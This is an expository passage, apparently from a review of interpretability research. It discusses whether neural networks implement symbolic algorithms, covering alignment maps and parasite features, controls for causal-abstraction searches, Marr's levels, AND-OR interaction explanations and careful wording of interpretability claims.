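|---|---|---|---|
| Two-check | linear | 100% | about 75% |
| One-check | linear | about 65% | 100% |
| Either | non-linear | about 100% | about 100% |

The researchers identified the right algorithm both times with linear maps, but couldn't tell the two algorithms apart with non-linear ones. This is the best evidence for allowing only linear maps, though it comes from small networks that they had trained to store the variables in a simple form.

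Allowing only linear maps can also hide real variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that encode a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's magnitude. A linear map can't separate identity from position when a symbol occurs more than once. In 2025 the paper reported no known variable in a pre-trained language model that required a non-linear map, but researchers who use only linear maps are unlikely to find one.

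### Parasite features

Linear maps can also produce false positives. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with an ordinary language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, and adds one unit. The unit is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when feminine. It has no outgoing links, so it can't affect anything the model does.

Suppose that another internal value controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". Because "man" and "woman" are both singular, let this value be −0.5 for both. An alignment map can replace the two values with their sum and their difference, which is a rotation apart from a change of scale. For "man" the sum is −1.5 and the difference, gender minus verb, is −0.5. For "woman" the sum is 0.5. If we put the woman's sum into the man's run and keep the man's difference, converting back gives a gender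 value of 0 and a verb value of +0.5:

| Run | Gender unit | Verb value | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" | +1 | −0.5 | is |
| Man, with the woman's gender unit | +1 | −0.5 | is |
| Man, with the woman's verb value | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| Man, with the woman's sum | 0 | +0.5 | are |

The subject's gender now seems to control whether the verb is singular or plural, though it doesn't do this in English or in the model. The map has joined two directions, which are particular weighted combinations of a layer's values. One only registers a property, and the other only affects the output. Copying the value along either direction alone changes nothing. Sutter and colleagues call the result of joining them a parasite feature.

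A rotation can do this only if the registered difference is large enough. In the example, it can raise the verb value by at most 1, so it would fail if the value started at −3. A general linear map has no such limit. When we swap one converted value, the result is

new values = base + [r · (source − base)] w

where "base" and "source" are the original values in the two runs, r is the direction that the map reads and w is the direction it writes. A rotation forces r and w to be the same. Other linear maps can read gender, multiply it by a large factor and write it into the verb value.

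Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can create a parasite feature whenever the model has a registering direction and a steering direction, and inputs of the same class are similar enough along the registering direction. Without that similarity, the map's multiplication would also magnify small differences within a class until they changed the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

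### Gender, verbs and carried digits

Real models encode many properties that they don't use for a particular task, although they have no added inert unit. Sutter and colleagues searched several models for the false link between gender and verb number. They used rotations alone, and rotations followed by a linear step that changed only two of the converted values. They trained these maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others.

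In Qwen2-1.5B, swapping the supposed gender feature changed the odds of a singular versus a plural verb about 17-fold in the predicted direction, in the layer where the swap worked best. A rotation alone changed them about 8-fold. In GPT-2 Medium, a rotation alone worked just as well as the swap, changing the odds about 13-fold compared with about 12-fold. A map fitted to genuine number agreement in Pythia-1B changed the odds about 74-fold. The false links had weaker effects, but a researcher who saw only the 17-fold change might well report it as a discovery.

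The second experiment tests the carry in addition, a variable that people have proposed, whereas nobody would seriously propose that gender controls verb number. To add 27 and 64 by the usual method, we carry a 1 from the units to the tens, but in 18 + 11 there is nothing to carry. If a model uses a carry variable, copying its value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

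Earlier researchers had failed to find this carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B with rotations, though the model gets over 99% of such sums right. The map with the extra linear step appeared to find it, and swapping it usually changed the answer by 10, as predicted. Sutter and colleagues then repeated the search for changes of 1 to 9 instead of 10, and the new maps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for each number. No method of addition uses a carry worth 7, so success with 10 is poor evidence that the model uses a carry variable.

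They also removed the two dimensions that the map had found. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. The model therefore hardly needs the map's two dimensions to add, although models can sometimes compensate for a removed part.

The geometry supports the same conclusion. Sums with and without a carry differed along one direction in these two dimensions, but the answer changed when the researchers moved the model's state in the perpendicular direction. For genuine number agreement, moving the state along the direction that separated singular from plural subjects also changed the verb.

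This shows that a high score with a linear map isn't enough to establish that Llama has a carry variable. Llama might still have one, but store it non-linearly.

Researchers already knew of a related illusion, in which a map uses a steering direction that is normally inactive. Defenders of the method answered that an intervention can involve parts of a network with no downstream effect and still be faithful. That answer helps less with parasite features, because their steering direction may be active in normal use and the fault is in joining it to an unrelated property.

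### Requiring new inputs, or simpler maps

A map that works like a lookup table should fail on inputs that weren't in the table. In the first Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from the map's training data. Sutter and colleagues repeated the search on the largest model, using different names for training and testing the map. This is a held-out-symbol test of the map instead of the network. They could no longer find a working map for the untrained model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear one fairly well.

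This separation is impressive, but new inputs don't always expose a false match. The untrained MLPs scored over 80% on random objects that the search had never used. Parasite features also pass the test, because the registering and steering directions both work on new inputs.

In another of the 2026 experiments, the researchers gave Llama sentences that described a subject with two adjectives, such as "impressive and rewarding", and asked whether the sentiment was positive or negative. The search linked the answer to whether the subject was entertainment or food. It trained on subjects such as "movie" and "dinner", and the researchers tested what it found on new subjects, such as "concert" and "breakfast", and new adjectives. Swapping the type of subject changed the odds between "positive" and "negative" about 37-fold, although the adjectives should have determined the answer.

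Another proposal is to penalize complex maps. Researchers had the same debate about probes, the classifiers that detect information inside a network, because a complex probe can learn a task by itself. Some compared a probe's score on the real labels with its score on arbitrary ones, and others measured how much information the probe needed. Sutter and colleagues say that this debate never produced an agreed standard, and they know of no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

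Plotting the two against each other is still useful. In the largest Pythia model, simpler maps began to work as the model learned the task, which we'd expect if training organised the relevant information. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so even they may have learned part of the task. A complexity penalty would also hardly affect the maps that found parasite features, because their extra linear step adds at most four numbers to a rotation.

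### The philosophical defence

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* defines implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether a network implements an algorithm without saying which maps are allowed, and that choice should depend on what we want the explanation to do. The paper recommends judging such questions by how well an explanation accounts for generalisation and helps with prediction.

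This is a good answer to the triviality theorem, because a definition that is trivial when every map is allowed may still be useful when only a few are. But researchers still have to decide which maps to allow, and parasite features show that requiring the maps to be linear is not enough of a safeguard.

According to the paper, part of a system represents something only if the part carries information about that thing, the system uses that information for the task, and the part can be wrong about it. The gender unit fails the second condition because the model doesn't use it to choose verbs.

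One of the paper's own examples shows that the condition is harder to apply than it looks. In a circuit for the matching task, one part computes B₁ but has no influence on the output. Another part computes the whole answer directly from the four inputs. Converting these two values into new ones makes the circuit exactly match the algorithm with B₁ and B₂. The paper allows that, in a sense, this circuit represents whether the first pair matches, though only indirectly.

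That seems too generous if we want to know how the circuit gets its answers, because we could delete the first part without changing any of them. The circuit resembles the model with the added gender unit, except that its inert part registers something relevant to the task, which makes the false explanation much more tempting.

### Which experiments the objections affect

These objections apply most directly to experiments that fit a map to the desired output, such as the search that Sasaki and colleagues used for length comparisons. Their controls suggest that the search couldn't succeed in every case. But their preferred account scored about eight points above the next best one, which is modest evidence if a search can find variables that a network doesn't use.

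Yang and colleagues, by contrast, copied the whole outputs of attention heads. They chose the heads by their scores but didn't fit a map, so no fitted map could supply an algorithm that the model lacked. Copying whole outputs also can't create the false link in the gender example. If we copy both values from the woman's run, the gender unit becomes +1 and the verb value stays at −0.5, so the model still writes "is". However, whole outputs may contain more than the variable of interest, as Quirke found for a head that seemed to carry an arithmetic operation.

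Other researchers also avoid fitting a map to the output. They add the average difference between two sets of prompts, as Li and Webb did to measure the flip rate. In the gender example, the average difference is 2 for the gender unit and 0 for the verb value, so adding it doesn't affect the verb. If the feminine sentences also contained more plural subjects, the difference would include number and adding it would affect the verb. Li and Webb reduced this risk by building both sets of prompts from the same tokens.

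Multiplying an average makes small impurities matter. If the difference in the verb value were 0.04 instead of 0, adding it once would have no noticeable effect, but adding it 25 times would raise the value from −0.5 to +0.5 and produce "are". Wessel used a factor of 25 when she made Gemma repeat the first or second token of a prompt. An impurity is an unlikely explanation for her result, because the two averages had different effects and each effect was the correct one, but adding random directions of the same size would be a useful comparison.

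| Intervention | Could the map supply the algorithm? | Could it create a parasite feature? | Other main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted non-linear map | Yes | Yes | Memorised training inputs |
| Fitted linear map or rotation | Less easily | Yes | Missing a variable stored non-linearly |
| Copying whole head outputs | No | No | Copying unrelated information too |
| Adding an average difference | No | Only if it overlaps with a steering direction | Prompts that differ in more than one way |

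### Controls for a fitted map

Researchers should run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If it scores about as well there, the score probably comes from the map rather than from anything the network learned. The map needs as much training on the untrained copy as in the main experiment, because its error can drop late. For the smallest untrained Pythia model, the error barely changed between 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then dropped suddenly. Stopping at 5,000 steps would have wrongly suggested that the map fails on an untrained network.

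Researchers should also search for algorithms that the network almost certainly doesn't use. The most informative ones keep the proposed variable but change its effect, such as a carry that adds seven instead of one, or solve the same task through different intermediate steps. The proposed algorithm should do clearly better than these. This control can expose parasite features that a test on an untrained network may miss, because an untrained network might lack the steering directions those features need.

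A low score doesn't rule out the proposed algorithm, since the search can also fail for technical reasons. Of five versions of the largest Pythia model trained from different random starting weights, one learned the task with the names, but the algorithm scored poorly on it even with a non-linear map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that they hadn't trained the map well enough.

Finally, the test inputs should differ from the training inputs in whatever the map could have memorised. For the ABA and ABB patterns, that means fitting the map on one set of tokens and testing it on another. The test should also include swaps between inputs where the variable has the same value, because these should not change the answer. In the sentiment experiment, swaps between two sentences about the same type of subject still changed the odds about fourfold.

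## Stating what the result explains

"The model adds numbers" can mean that the model's outputs are correct sums or that something inside it carries out addition. A high test score may be enough to support the first claim, but the second needs evidence about the procedure the model uses. Much of the disagreement about symbols in neural networks comes from sentences that can be read either way.

### The problem and the procedure

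The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain a system that processes information. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and what a correct solution is. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry them out. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of a cash register, which at the computational level performs addition. The computational description would be true whether the register added in decimal or binary, with gears or transistors.

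To find whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer, a language model could use different procedures, such as converting the units or weighing rough cues.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the levels of algorithm and implementation can be hard to separate in neural networks. In Marcus's copying network, for example, the weight of 1.0 is both the rule and the part that carries it out.

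Griffiths and colleagues propose using Marr's levels to resolve the debate about symbols. Logic can be used to define which conclusions follow from some premises, or as a hypothesis about the steps someone takes to reach them. When a person or a network draws logically correct conclusions, the behaviour may support only the first use. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that symbolic systems describe the problems people and networks have to solve, while the procedures may be something else that closely approximates those systems. The networks they discuss learned from language, computer code and mathematics, so training rewarded them for approximating symbolic systems.

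Researchers used to infer a symbolic procedure from three abilities: combining familiar parts, producing new structures, and learning from very little data. Learning from little data depends on a learner's inductive biases, which are its preferences among the solutions that fit the data. Told that "1,2 → 3" is valid, one learner might guess that "3,4 → 5" is too, because it prefers rules based on the number line. Another might guess "3,4 → 3", because it prefers strings that share characters with the example. Neural networks can now show all three abilities, so Griffiths and colleagues conclude that researchers can no longer use them to tell which procedure a system uses. They don't claim that networks think as people do or that symbols are irrelevant to cognition.

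Behaviour can still rule out particular procedures. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which ten names and ten predicates form 100 sentences. A speaker might know what each of the 20 words means and how to combine them, or might have learned 100 separate sentence meanings. Either way, the speaker understands the same sentences. Evans proposed introducing a new name, z, in the sentence Fz and checking whether the speaker also understands z with other predicates, as in Gz and Hz. A speaker who has only learned the 100 sentence meanings shouldn't understand these new sentences. But a network that passes this test could be using any procedure that extends to new names, including the similarity-based matching that Boix-Adserà and colleagues analysed.

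A computational description is also inherently limited as an explanation. It shows why 1.2 m is the right answer, which helps to explain why a well-trained model usually gives it, but it doesn't show which comparisons the model will get wrong.

### Implementation, approximation or elimination

McCoy and colleagues distinguish three views of how networks relate to symbols. Fodor, Pylyshyn and Marcus hold that a network can behave like a symbolic system only by implementing one. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and James McClelland argued in the 1980s that theories of cognition could do without symbols, and McClelland and others later called symbolic theories "occasionally useful but often misleading". Smolensky took a position in between, which he called limitivism. He held that networks approach symbolic systems in the limit but only approximate them in practice. McCoy and colleagues, who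 include Smolensky, favour this view.

| Reading | Evidence that would favour it | Evidence that would not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Networks implement symbols | Replacing a variable's value has the predicted effect for any symbol, and the remaining errors look like noise or limited memory | High scores on new inputs |
| Networks approximate symbols | Replacements usually work, but the exceptions depend on particular symbols or contexts in a regular way | Replacements that sometimes fail, with no known reason |
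| Explanations can do without symbols | An account based on learned similarities predicts successes and errors better than the symbolic accounts do | A failed search for variables |

McCoy and colleagues' main evidence comes from editing the internal values of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, as if those values encoded symbols in particular positions. Across 31 kinds of edit in arithmetic, logic, code and language, the model's answer changed as intended 90.3% of the time on average. The researchers argue that a true symbolic system would have responded correctly every time. But they estimated the vectors used in the edits, so some failures may come from estimation errors. The result is good evidence that symbols play some part in these tasks, but weak evidence that the model only approximates them.

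In another experiment, McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's internal values at the full stop. It was 71% accurate with values from GPT-OSS's middle layer. Its accuracy rose to 96% with idealised values, calculated from a formula that combines each word with its position, even though it had trained only on the real values. They conclude that the real values contain an imperfect version of the symbolic structure. That seems right, but exact symbols mixed with noise or unrelated information could produce the same result.

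Researchers could tell these apart by testing whether the model's departures from the symbolic formula do anything useful. When McCoy and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS's internal values with idealised ones on six symbolic tasks, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original model's. Researchers could try the same replacement on tasks that depend on tone or shades of meaning. If performance fell sharply, the departures would be part of how the model works.

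A symbolic structure in the representations also doesn't show how the network builds them. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a finished feather without explaining how feathers grow. Nor does the structure guarantee that a network that represents words and their roles separately will handle new combinations of them. They describe networks that were trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject and often made mistakes when it was the object. Training might produce orderly representations only for the combinations it includes.

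The blog essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* argues from recent results in mathematics that symbols are unnecessary. In 2024, a Google DeepMind system that reasoned in the formal language Lean reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold. In 2026, a general-purpose language model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for almost 90 years. The essay concludes that symbol systems are external tools, which people and networks can partly internalise with practice, and that the intelligence lies in recognising patterns and promising paths.

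These results show that a system can do advanced mathematics without designers building formal reasoning into it. They don't show what happens inside the network, which could have learned to bind variables without being designed to. The essay also argues that expert mathematicians make too many errors for human reasoning to be classically symbolic. But a symbolic system with a small memory would make errors too, so the kind of error matters more than the number. The disc network's dependence on colour is better evidence for the essay's view, though it concerns only one small network.

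*How Can Deep Neural Networks Inform Theory in Psychological Science?* points out that enthusiasts and sceptics often both assume that the insides of networks can't be described in psychological terms. Enthusiasts infer that the old theories are obsolete, and sceptics infer that networks are irrelevant to psychology. Experiments that find roles and bindings inside networks undermine both inferences. Different readings may also be right for different tasks, since one network can follow variables through some programs and use a shortcut on others.

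### Sparse symbolic patterns

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, use "symbolic" in a different way. They propose explaining a network's output as a sum of effects from simple logical patterns. An AND pattern adds its effect only when all the input parts it covers are present, and an OR pattern adds its effect when at least one is.

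Suppose a network scores how positive a film review is, and the review is "not good". We hide each word in turn, then both:

| Words left visible | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "good" | 2 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| "not" and "good" | −2 |

The effect of a pattern of two words is the score with both, minus the score with each one alone, plus the score with neither. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) gives the general formula for a set S of input parts:

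H(S) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|S|) f(x_T)

The sum runs over every subset T of S, |T| is the number of parts in T, and f(x_T) is the network's output when only those parts are visible. Here the effect is −2 − 2 + 0.5 + 0 = −3.5. Adding this to the separate effects of "good" (2) and "not" (−0.5) gives −2, the score for the whole review.

The sum would have matched whatever the four scores were. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) defines AND effects so that they reproduce the output for every choice of visible parts, and *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) proves that a function can be split into interactions of this general kind in exactly one way. The method therefore guarantees a perfect fit, so finding one isn't a discovery about the network.

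Zhang and colleagues found that a few AND and OR effects nearly account for a network's outputs. For language models, they chose ten words or phrases from each prompt, which gives 1,024 choices of which to hide and 2,048 possible effects. They searched for the set of effects with the smallest total size that still matched every output closely. Across the language and vision models they tested, an average of only 10 to 79 effects per input were large enough to matter. The 100 largest effects explained 99.7% of the variance in the outputs.

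But these patterns can't show how a network computes its outputs, because the researchers calculate them from the outputs alone. If we replaced the network with a table that stores its score for each of the 1,024 versions of the prompt, the same search would find the same patterns, although the table only looks up answers. Zhang and colleagues also trace the small number of patterns to the way the average output rises smoothly as more of the input becomes visible. They stress that their proof doesn't depend on the network's architecture, which makes the result more general but less useful for telling one mechanism from another.

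Zhang and colleagues accept that their explanation is "not fully equivalent to the true function" of the network. They attribute the patterns to the whole network, not to particular neurons. The patterns aren't abstract rules, since a pattern like "not AND good" is made of specific words. The logical model fits closely on versions of one prompt with parts hidden, so a new prompt needs a new model.

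The patterns can still be useful for prediction. In a network that detects glasses in photographs of faces, a list of 100 common patterns covered 83% of the important ones in an average picture. In another experiment, the researchers trained two image networks on separate halves of a data set. More than 70% of the effect of one-part patterns appeared in both networks, compared with about 33% for some six-part patterns. This gives more reason to doubt that a prediction will hold up on new data if it depends mostly on patterns with many parts, whatever procedure produced it.

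### Wording a verdict

Interpretability papers often use verbs that claim more than their evidence supports. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) found that roughly half of the claims it examined could be read as overstated in this way. If a classifier can detect a word's role from a network's internal values, those values contain information about the role. Showing that the network uses this information requires an intervention. Calling a set of parts "*the* circuit" also implies that no other set does the same job.

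*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) discusses a call by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues for severe tests of the claim that networks recognise objects as people do. A severe test is one that a claim would probably fail if it were false. A verdict should therefore give the score and name the alternatives that would have failed the test.

Here is an invented example. Researchers ask a language model to move the first word of a list to the end, so that "dax wug fep zil" becomes "wug fep zil dax". They give it two worked examples and no tools, and it must write the answer straight away. The lists contain three to eight made-up words, drawn at random on the day of the test. The results are:

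- **All words different:** 97% of the lists are right. The score is the same whether or not the words' embeddings resemble those in the worked examples.
- **One word, not the first, appears twice:** 58% are right.
- **A changed answer:** the researchers replace the last word the model has written with another word from the list, then let it continue. In 88% of cases it writes whatever follows the planted word in the list. In 9% it writes the word that it would have reached by counting positions.

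"The model has learned to rotate lists" would be a poor summary, because it predicts no trouble with repeated words. "The model only matches patterns" would be no better, since it doesn't say which patterns or what they predict. A graded verdict could read:

| Part of the verdict | Wording |
|---|---|
| Definition | "By 'rule' we mean an operation that mentions no particular word. We make no claim about variables inside the network." |
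| Boundary | "The claim is about the network together with the answer it is writing, without other working or tools." |
| Range | "It covers lists of three to eight made-up words, after two worked examples." |
| Finding | "The model mostly continues by finding the word it has just written and copying the next one." |
| Rivals excluded | "Stored answers and resemblance to the example words can't explain the scores. Counting positions can't be the main method." |
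| Errors predicted | "When a word appears twice, the first mistake should usually come straight after it." |

According to this result, the model follows an abstract rule, but not the one that describes the task. The two rules give the same answer whenever all the words are different, so we couldn't have used the 97% result to tell them apart.

The word "mostly" is needed because the model must also use some information besides the last word. If it looked only at the last word and chose at random between the two places where that word appears, it would have to choose correctly twice and would get about 25% of those lists right. It got 58%. The 9% of cases that fit counting suggest what the other information might be, but they don't establish it.

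The prediction about errors makes the finding easy to challenge. If the first mistakes were spread evenly through the list, the researchers would have to withdraw the finding, even though every score in their report was correct.

### Explaining behaviour without knowing the mechanism

Some explanations, such as those based on training data, don't depend on whether the network is symbolic. T5 gave the wrong answers in the reversal test because its training examples had tied each group of letters to one class. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues tested this by changing the examples, and the errors largely disappeared on two of the three detection tasks.

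Another is a description of which inputs cause errors. A model that compares lengths is more likely to fail when the larger number comes with the smaller unit and the lengths are close. A user can then ask the model to convert the units first, even without knowing whether its errors come from rough cues or inaccurate conversion. The description is only reliable for inputs like those tested, because the two mechanisms could behave differently on other inputs.

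Interventions on written steps also support limited causal claims. If changing a written carry from 2 to 4 changes the product accordingly, the answer depended on that carry in that calculation. This holds whether the network computed 9 × 7 or retrieved a stored answer.

The computational description remains useful for similar reasons. Goodale and Mascarenhas allow that speakers of their four-sentence language might store the sentences as a list, which may even be the most efficient way. But the symbolic description would still be needed to explain why every speaker has all four sentences. Similarly, knowing that a network's task is addition helps explain why separately trained networks give the same sums, even if each computes them differently.

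Predictions about inputs very different from those tested depend on the mechanism. If a model adds three-digit numbers correctly, we can't infer from its score whether it will add thirty-digit ones. Anyone who expects it to succeed because it "knows how to add", or to fail because it "only memorised sums", is assuming a particular procedure.
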